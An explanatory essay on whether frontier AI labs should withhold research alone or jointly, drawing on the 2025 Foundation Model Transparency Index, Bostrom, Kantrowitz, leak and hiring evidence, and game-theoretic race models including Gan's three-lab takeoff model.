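# Restricting AI Research Disclosure: Frontier Labs Acting Alone or Together

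## What does it mean for AI labs to restrict disclosure, alone or together?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Research disclosure means making public how a lab built a model, or what it learned in building it, through papers, code, reports or a download of the model itself. A lab restricts disclosure when it holds some of this back. Labs can do so alone or together, and much of the argument about secrecy in AI depends on which they do.

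Publishing was still normal in 2017, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. An annual scorecard by university researchers, which marks companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public, gives a rough idea of more recent practice. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop comes from stricter questions and a different set of companies, but seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower in 2025. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other ingredients of a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three points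 at most.

### What a lab can disclose

"Publishing" covers several largely unrelated things. The table lists seven, with counts from Wan and colleagues, who examined the flagship models of 13 companies.

| What a lab can disclose | What it consists of | How many of 13 companies did so in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numerical parameters. Anyone who has them can run the model, and a model with downloadable weights is an open-weight model | 5 |
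| Code | The software that trains and runs the model | 1 released code sufficient for outsiders to do both |
| Training methods | The recipe: the architecture, the stages of training and their objectives | About half described the stages and objectives |
| Data | What the model learned from, how much of it, and how the lab cleaned it | 5 gave the size of the data |
| Measured capabilities | Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
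| Safety methods | Techniques for preventing harmful behaviour | 8 listed the safeguards they had trained into the model |
| Plans | Goals, forecasts and intended products | 9 published a roadmap |

Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A lab can disclose one item in the table and withhold the next. It isn't very useful to ask whether OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek is "more open", because the two disclose nearly opposite things in the 2025 index. OpenAI satisfied 60% of the indicators on risks and 80% of those on safeguards, but none on computing power or on basic facts about the model such as its size. DeepSeek satisfied only 20% on risks and 20% on safeguards, but 44% on computing power and 75% on the basic facts, and it released the weights.

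The rows also differ in what a reader can do with the information. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) separated technical information (papers, data, source code) from strategic information (goals, timelines, who sits on an ethics board). She thought papers were less dangerous than code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description. She also proposed that a lab could publish the code that defines what a system is optimising for and withhold the code that does the optimising.

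It also matters whether a lab withholds capability methods, which make models more able or cheaper to train, or safety methods, which make them safer. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't spill over too much into other forms of openness. But the two kinds of method can overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credited "alignment" training, the stage that teaches a model to behave as its makers intend, with improving both adherence to desired behaviour and factual accuracy. A detailed paper on such a step would help a reader build a product that is better as well as safer.

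### Between full publication and silence

IBM comes closest to full publication. Its Granite model met all 34 indicators on ingredients, and IBM also reported that one version cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final training run. This was a small model, far from the frontier, so IBM probably had less to lose by disclosing this. Bostrom imagined an even more open lab, with always-on webcams and microphones through which outsiders could follow its meetings.

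A milder restriction is delay. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported, on the word of seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), which describes that report, the company had added stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its competitive edge. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says management held some papers for up to six months and blocked others altogether. All of these claims rest on anonymous staff. Labs also delay model cards, which set out a model's tests and limits, so people may use a product before they can see its test results. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the equivalent for its Deep Research tool weeks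 late.

Labs can also publish a report without training details. The standard example is the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI gave exam scores, benchmark results and a long discussion of risks but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI explained that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models by fitting a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training. It plotted the curve with the axis rescaled so that GPT-4's computing power equalled 1, which lets readers see that the prediction worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 took.

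A lab can also disclose to a chosen audience. OpenAI said in the same report that it planned to give further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades how much a lab might share with outside evaluators. For internal safety tests, the minimal level is a set of assertions about what the lab ran and found, and the comprehensive level is the full internal reports, with methods, thresholds and results, plus transcripts of staff trying to make the model misbehave. A lab could give the same material to a government agency in a private briefing without publishing any of it. Bostrom's point that openness about capabilities would let a government see when it needed to step in also applies to such a briefing,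 since the agency would need the test results but not the training code.

A lab might instead share its research with only a few other companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that frontier labs should coordinate on safety research so that competition doesn't push them to skimp on safeguards. This would mean sharing more than they do now. But if the labs shared their findings only with each other, university researchers and start-ups would have no more access than if each lab kept its findings secret.

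At the most restrictive end, the French company Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney scored zero on all 34 indicators about the ingredients of their models. Both still published terms of use and a log of changes, as did every company in the index.

### Unilateral, parallel and coordinated restriction

A restriction is unilateral when one lab decides to withhold research, whatever the others do. It is parallel when several labs each decide to withhold research without an agreement. It is coordinated when several labs withhold research under an agreement, a shared standard or a government rule. A common rule is a limit that binds every competing lab equally, so it is stronger than an agreement among some of them.

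Parallel and coordinated restriction can look identical from outside. Five of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle, and some of them withhold nearly the same information. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum arranged this, and suggested that each company wants to avoid a bad ranking and has little to gain from a very good one.

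The overlap is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two companies that both disclose little will agree on most indicators automatically: Midjourney and xAI, with 14 points each, matched on 88. Meta, a Forum member, matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. And companies in the same circumstances may go quiet for the same reason without ever speaking to one another. Several AI developers face copyright suits over their training data, for instance, which gives each of them cause to say little about it. (Antitrust law has its own idea of what counts as an agreement, and it doesn't require a signed document.)

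Restricting disclosure can have different effects depending on whether one lab does it or all of them do. Bostrom made this point about openness. He argued that a general rule pushing every developer to publish would reduce what each could earn from its discoveries, so companies might invest less in research, and he judged the net effect on the speed of progress ambiguous. If one lab opened up for altruistic reasons, the other labs' incentives would mostly stay the same. He thought this would plausibly speed up progress, although he cited an economic model in which even this slows it. The effects of secrecy can't be inferred by simply reversing these conclusions, but his method of analyzing the one-lab and every-lab cases separately does seem to apply.

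### Pacing and limits on access

Two other policies often get mixed up with withholding research.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. Bostrom gives the example of a developer whose system is fully functional but needs six more months of work before anyone can control it safely. Whether the developer can wait that long depends on its lead, the time a rival would need to match its present capability. Publishing methods shortens that lead, so secrecy now might make a pause possible later. But a lab can adopt either policy without the other. It can keep its methods secret and still develop models as fast as possible, or stop training new models and publish everything it has learned so far.

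Limiting access means restricting who may use a finished model. Google has described starting with internal tests, then moving to trusted outside testers and a small share of users, and adding countries and languages in phases. These steps don't determine what Google publishes about how it built the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public but withheld details of how it was built. A lab could also do the reverse, describing a method in full but never releasing the model it trained that way.

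Disclosure and access overlap in places. Releasing a model's weights both discloses them and gives outsiders unlimited access to the model. When a lab keeps a model internal, outsiders also learn less about what is possible. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what labs would do with models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One interviewee called internal-only use a big risk factor because "there's just less information".

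### Safety and commercial advantage

Labs say they withhold research because it could help someone do harm or help a competitor. OpenAI gave both reasons in the GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which mattered more or which reason applied to each omission.

Google similarly argued to the index team that exact figures for computing power could show competitors its approach and help bad actors reverse-engineer the system. It declined to describe its training data partly because of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material where the lab will collect it. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic used a stock sentence that mentions only competitive advantage and intellectual property.

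Outsiders usually can't determine a lab's real motive for withholding research, because they would need to see the details it is withholding. For example, they can't judge whether a training method is dangerous if they haven't seen it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and notes that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the models.

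The information a lab withholds is a partial clue to its reasons. Google also refused to disclose the total cost of developing its model, calling it confidential business information, and it is hard to see what harm a criminal could do with that number. A lab worried mainly about misuse should be fairly open about its costs and safety methods, and guarded about its capability methods. Wan and colleagues noticed that Anthropic and Google both described how they protect their model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point, though they cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators. So security concerns don't always rule out useful disclosure.

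A lab's attitude to its rivals' papers may also indicate why it withholds its own. A lab that fears misuse should want its rivals to withhold theirs too, whereas one that only wants an edge should be happy to read whatever they publish. This test is imperfect, because established companies could also profit from a joint silence that keeps knowledge from newcomers. A lab may also have neither motive. For example, a company facing a copyright suit may be following its lawyers' advice.

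### Three labs and one method

Suppose labs A, B and C each discover the same training method, which makes models far better at breaking into computer systems. It runs on modest hardware, so a criminal group could use it. A decides that the method is too hazardous to publish, but B publishes a paper on it.

Once B publishes, A's silence protects nobody. The criminal group and every other lab can read B's paper, so C's decision no longer matters. B could have published without being reckless, because its researchers wanted credit or because it believed that the people defending computer systems needed to know. If A had been the only lab with the method, its silence would have kept the method private until somebody else found it. With three labs, the method becomes public as soon as any one of them publishes it.

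Parallel restriction would have worked if B had happened to make the same judgement as A, but nothing obliged it to. An agreement would have obliged B to hold back, but agreements are awkward to reach. A first has to find out whether B and C have the method, and it is hard to ask without hinting at what the method is. Once they agree, each has to trust the others, and Krakovna noted that it is hard to verify how much technical information a company is sharing. The agreement also wouldn't bind a fourth lab that makes the discovery next year. Even if everyone kept to it, A, B and C could all go on training models with the method, because the agreement only covers publication.

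## Does a lab that stops publishing help its less cautious rivals?

Stopping publication doesn't in itself give a rival anything. A lab that withholds a paper keeps its models, staff and computing power, and its rivals have one fewer paper to read. But if a lab stops development and trains no new models for three months while its rivals carry on, they gain up to three months on it.

The worry that a careful lab will fall behind reckless ones is mostly about stopping development. In September 2026, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the big labs seem to see slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) warn that a lab that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work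 and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Neither argument applies to a lab that stops publishing but keeps developing at the same pace.

So if a lab that stops publishing on its own helps less cautious rivals, it must do so indirectly, by slowing its own work or by changing how other labs behave. Both seem possible, and whether they outweigh the direct benefit of not publishing depends a lot on the lab.

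### Why secrecy might protect a careful leader

The main argument for secrecy comes from Bostrom, who framed it as a drawback of openness. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they can all read the same algorithms or run the same code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the state of the art and the race gets closer.

In a close race, the leader can't easily pause for safety work. In Bostrom's example that work takes six months, so a leader only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing it. The more teams are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

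The leader also can't easily accept a worse product. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with plenty of slack could use the safe one until researchers found a safety method that slowed the AI less, or until the leader had secured enough global coordination to keep the unsafe version out of use, but a leader with no slack would fall behind.

Secrecy keeps the developers' methods unequal, so it can preserve both options. But a lab doesn't have to use either, and it could use a longer lead to sell more products.

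A toy model from Bostrom, which he calls too simple to be realistic, gives some sense of how much withholding an idea slows a rival down. Suppose a developer needs k key ideas to build a system, and each researcher finds any given idea at rate r per year. Within y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) and all k ideas with probability p^k. A group of n researchers finds a given idea with the higher probability q = 1 − e^(−rny) and all k with probability q^k.

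Bostrom used the model to show that closed development favours big groups, but it also applies to withholding. Each idea the leader withholds is one more that a rival has to find, so it multiplies the rival's chance of success by p or q. If p is 10%, one secret cuts a lone researcher's chances to a tenth. Ten such researchers working together find each idea with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so the same secret cuts their chances by only about a third. The rivals a frontier lab worries about have many more than ten researchers, so on this model secrecy mostly delays universities and small companies.

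Bostrom thought that if dangerous AI was still far off, anything a lab published now would spread widely anyway before the final stage of the race. A lab could therefore start open and close later. But then nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Such a promise would be valuable because developers who expect a share even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a formal model in which full and immediate publication by every lab removes the private reason to race, but publication by one lab alone does not.

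### How secrets get out

Stopping publication closes only one of the ways a lab's ideas can reach others. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some insights. A lab can lock up model weights on a few servers, but insights are also in documents, messages and people's heads. The full RAND report concludes that they are harder to protect than weights, though it doesn't consider the problem intractable. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that algorithmic secrets will soon matter more than a cluster ten or a hundred times larger, and claims that a spy could learn them by going to parties in San Francisco.

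Staff also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem because top researchers often move between the leading companies.

Even if a lab stops publishing, rivals can learn from the products it releases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough shows others what is possible and leads them to put more effort into reproducing it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Rivals can also train cheaper models on a product's answers. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out what makes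 it perform so well. Preventing this kind of copying would require limiting access to the model, since withholding papers does nothing to stop it.

Leaks from a lab that has stopped publishing don't benefit everyone equally. A university group that relies on papers loses access to the lab's research, while a rival that can hire the lab's staff, or is willing to steal from it, keeps some. A less scrupulous competitor could therefore improve its position relative to other outsiders, even though it knows less than it would if the lab had kept publishing.

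### An illustration of the lead in months

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival because it has more computing power. Secrecy about its methods adds d months, so its lead is 2 + d months. The lab then stops development for three months to do safety work while its rival carries on. Its lead afterward is 2 + d − 3, or d − 1 months.

If the leader publishes everything, d is 0 and the rival ends up a month ahead. If d is 1, the two end up level, so secrecy must add at least one month to the leader's lead for it to pause without falling behind. If the leader wants to keep the two-month lead its computing power gave it, secrecy must add three months.

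Leaks raise both thresholds. If a share s of the secrecy advantage leaks, secrecy only adds (1 − s)d months.

| Share that leaks | d needed to end the pause level | d needed to end it two months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 3 months |
| A quarter | 1.3 months | 4 months |
| Half | 2 months | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 4 months | 12 months |

Leaks hurt the leader more during the pause, because a lab that has stopped developing isn't producing new secrets to replace the leaked ones. If the rival recovers half a month of the leader's advantage in each month of the pause, d must be 2.5 at the start for the two to finish level.

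It is hard to know what d is in practice. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives a very rough guide. In it, a well-connected researcher outside the labs estimates that joining a frontier lab would teach him as much as seeing about 2.5 months into the future. If d were 2.5, the leader in the example could lose 60% of it to leaks and still finish level. But he was estimating how useful the information would be for making AI go well, not how much it would speed up a competitor. *How useful is the information you get* also warns that two months of information might represent far more once AI progress speeds up.

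Secrecy may also slow the leader's own progress by c months. The leader then finishes level with its rival only when (1 − s)d − c = 1. If d is 3 months, half of it leaks and c is half a month, the two finish level, and any larger c puts the rival in front. The argument that closing alone backfires therefore depends mostly on c being large.

### Staff who want to publish

The most concrete disadvantage for a lab that stops publishing is in hiring. Bostrom argued that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers, and that this matters most to the most talented young researchers. All the industry researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) still thought publishing was important. Some researchers took Apple's silence as a sign that its programme wasn't very advanced.

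A lab that stops publishing may have to pay more to hire scientists. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received and found that firms that let their scientists publish paid 25% less on average, so firms that forbade publishing paid about a third more. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept jobs with different publishing rules. Abler scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, although a significant share of the sample cared little about publishing and some saw it as a burden. A lab could hire those people for little extra pay, but its workforce would probably be weaker.

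AI researchers may not behave like biologists, and frontier labs can afford to pay a third more. There is some suggestive evidence from Google DeepMind. One researcher there told the Financial Times, according to ITdaily, that being unable to publish is "a career killer". *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder noted that the fall coincided with tighter publication rules.

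I wouldn't put much weight on this, since current and former staff blamed the departures on rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which isn't known for disclosing how it builds its models. Anthropic also hired 22 people for each departure in 2025. If the leading labs are all fairly closed, a researcher who wants to publish gains little by moving between them. A lab probably loses more by stopping publication if its competitors still publish.

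### Kantrowitz and the errors that secrecy protects

Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy weakens whoever keeps it in the long run. He was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. He accepted that publishing helps the adversary, but thought it helps the publisher more.

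Kantrowitz argued that science advances by trying new ideas and eliminating errors, and that secrecy interferes with both. An unconventional idea rarely wins inside a hierarchy, so its inventor usually has to convince people outside first, which is difficult if the project is secret. He distinguished "ordinary" errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anybody powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of money, politics or prestige. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and meetings, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle. He thought secrecy did the most damage to large advances, because small ones mostly need good planning.

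He also thought that secrecy corrupts, because people learn to use it to hide mistakes and get ahead, and the habit spreads. But this takes time, so an organisation that recruits good people in an emergency can use secrecy effectively for a short period. This is how he explained the success of secret American science in the Second World War. His view fits Bostrom's idea of opening early and closing late, since a lab would then be secret for only a short time.

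Kantrowitz offers few cases and admits that researchers like him are biased towards openness. His best example comes from cryptography, where Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz infers that the agency expected those countries' secret programmes to miss things that a small open group would find, and he sees no reason why American secret programmes would do better.

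*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by Gross, provides firmer evidence from the Second World War, when the US patent office issued secrecy orders covering more than 11,000 patent applications. It lifted them en masse when the war ended. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also drove the affected firms to patent in other areas, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for long periods, so secrecy also slowed the work that would have built on them. But the government imposed these orders, whereas a lab can choose which findings to hide. The lost follow-on work would also have helped rivals, so the study doesn't show who would have come out ahead.

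One objection to applying Kantrowitz to companies is that they often develop products in secret, and many of them do very well. Customers quickly notice if a new model is worse than a competitor's, so a company can't cherish that error for long. I think this answers him on capability but not on safety. Bostrom observed that developers can delude themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety. A lab's cherished error is likely to be something like "our safeguards work", and hiding the evidence for that belief seems much more harmful than hiding a training trick for a few months.

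### Rivals who keep publishing, and rivals who copy

If a careful lab stops publishing, outside researchers will use whatever is still available, which may be a less careful rival's code, models and tests. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that companies can use selective openness to strengthen their own technical standards and steer innovation. The rival would get free improvements from everyone who builds on its tools, and students would start their first jobs already knowing how to use them. The careful lab would also have less influence over which safeguards become normal. It can avoid some of this loss by continuing to publish its tools while withholding its best training methods.

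Other labs may also become secretive in response, even if they don't share the first lab's concerns. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicting that everyone would soon see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. It also reports the observation that companies became secretive around the time their models became economically useful, when secrecy let them keep more of the value. Rivals therefore have a good commercial reason to copy the first lab's secrecy, but usually not its caution.

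If its rivals also stopped publishing, the careful lab would lose access to their papers. Until then, it has an advantage, since it can read their work and add its own secret ideas. Outsiders would be worse off too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. But it's unclear how much one lab's example would influence the others, since each already had a commercial reason to stop publishing.

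### Leaders, followers and self-assessment

A lab has the strongest case for stopping publication on its own when it is ahead, has ideas its rivals lack, and would use the extra time for safety. An incautious leader that stops publishing also gets a longer lead, but it may not use the time for safety, and more careful labs find it harder to catch up. The world might then be safer if the leader published.

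A careful lab that is behind can't gain the option to pause by ceasing to publish, because it has no lead to use up. If it is two months behind and pauses for three, it will be about five months behind. It might still withhold a method to avoid helping an incautious leader. But it will often have less money than the leader to compensate researchers for not publishing, and it probably relies more on other people's ideas, so it would suffer more if other labs stopped publishing in response.

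All of this assumes that a lab knows whether it is careful. Bostrom wrote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented, whether or not they are, so any lab can persuade itself that its own secrecy is beneficial.

### Publishing safety methods and goals

Bostrom argues for openness about safety methods mostly because it lets outsiders contribute. Outsiders are less prone to a project's groupthink. They may also be more willing than insiders to work on safety, since the gains go to everyone rather than to a single developer. He concedes, however, that some outsiders would prefer capability work because it's more fun or a better way to show skill.

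He favoured openness about goals and governance for a different reason. If a lab's competitors believe they would still gain from its success, they have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He suggested that labs back this up by, for example, owning stock in one another or setting up joint research ventures. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a lab publish who inside it can stop a training run and who is accountable for approving one. This reveals nothing about the lab's methods for improving capabilities, so a lab could do it alone with little competitive disadvantage.

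Openness about capabilities and forecasts helps governments and the public prepare, but Bostrom cites a simple model in which it makes racing worse even if it reveals nothing about how to build the system.

Some safety methods, like the alignment training that improved GPT-4's factual accuracy, also make models more useful, which complicates the decision to publish them. The leader loses nothing by publishing a method that makes a model safer but slower, but an incautious rival will probably ignore it. If a method makes a model both safer and more useful, the rival will adopt it, and the leader's advantage will shrink. In the earlier illustration, a leader with a d of 1 that publishes a method worth half a month to its rival will finish its pause half a month behind. So the safety methods an incautious rival is most likely to adopt are often the ones that reduce the leader's advantage most.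 The leader might publish anyway if it thinks the rival's model will be dangerous without the method. Or it could publish test results that show what the method achieves and withhold the method itself, though this would make its claims harder to check.

Labs also withhold safety-relevant work that they could publish with little or no loss of their technical lead. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and according to ITdaily it sometimes did this to avoid looking hostile. Such a paper might help OpenAI fix the flaw, but competitors would learn very little from it about how to build Gemini, so withholding it can't give Google much time for a pause.

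## What do formal models say about acting alone and acting together?

Economists and AI researchers have used game theory to study what happens when one lab holds back and its rivals don't. In a typical model, a few labs each make a choice, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no lab can do better by changing only its own. Most of these models are about how fast labs develop AI or how many precautions they skip, and very few are about whether to publish. The models are still relevant to secrecy, partly because several vary what the labs know about one another.

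### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how careful to be, but being careful slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. A team does best if it builds a safe AI itself, worst if there is a disaster, and somewhere in between if a rival builds a safe one. So each team cuts precautions until the added risk of disaster if it wins outweighs the added chance of winning.

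Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

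Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e measures hostility between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the hostility between them grows.

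Knowing more makes the teams behave worse. If each team knows only its own capability x, it picks s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner picks s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so it gambles when the runner-up is close. Three examples, calculated from the formulas, give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
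|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge in some cases, but public knowledge is safer in the last row, where enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot.

The information in this model covers only how capable each team is, not how to build anything, so it corresponds to a lab's published test results rather than its training methods. Taken literally, the model implies that labs should hide their benchmark scores. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies and discoveries, because this builds trust, and lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model. Labs do roughly the reverse, since nearly all of them publish test results and many say little about their methods.

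Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which luck plays a part. The probability of winning depends on the gap in performance and on a number m, called decisiveness. When m is 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the leader always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

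Making capabilities public can help or hurt. If two states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above it. They illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built in a hurry. By the time it corrected its estimates in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of the danger of public knowledge is the space race, in which the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the contest was close. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they don't test it.

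Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which investments will pay off, and higher later. On that view, labs should reveal their capabilities early and keep them private near the end. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would put AI at an early stage, but that is harder to assume now.

### Three racing labs and a common rule

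In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much faster labs develop AI when each sets its own speed than when a common rule sets one speed for all. The model's inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates of any real lab's position. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

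Three labs each want to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, a stretch that Gan calls the takeoff period. Each lab spends a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, on capability research and 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

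A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Some of the danger comes from having a capable model in use and accumulates each month, and some comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Going slowly therefore means reaching each stage with more safety knowledge but spending longer there.

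If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times a single lab's business. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, from a third if all three labs are level to 55% if the lab is one year ahead of two level rivals.

Gan then asks what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The benefit is the resulting fall in total danger, which Gan measures as a cumulative hazard and calls the value of a month, V. (A hazard of 1% a month for a year amounts to about an 11% chance of catastrophe.) The cost depends on who decides:

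- Under a common rule, delay costs the industry only the discount rate r, which is 0.25% a month. Some lab wins the prize whatever the speed, so speed earns the group nothing extra. The rule therefore accepts a month of delay if V is at least 0.25%.
- A lab deciding alone carries only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the other two carry the rest. It still keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Even with no prize at stake, it needs V to be at least 3r, or 0.75%. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
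- The contest for the prize adds κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With κ at 0.075, N at 3 and π at 0.5, this is 7.5%.

A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The main results follow from these thresholds:

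| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed has no effect on the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

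The 18 months and the 75% are inputs. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted κ until spending half was each lab's best choice. The model's result of 69 months comes from labs almost stopping capability research, and no government or industry body is likely to impose that. The row with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a common rule might do.

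### How much of the gap comes from the contest

A common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. How much of that drop is due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance to 12%, which attributes 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91%, to the contest. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or about 39%. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

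The starting level of danger matters too. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap if it goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

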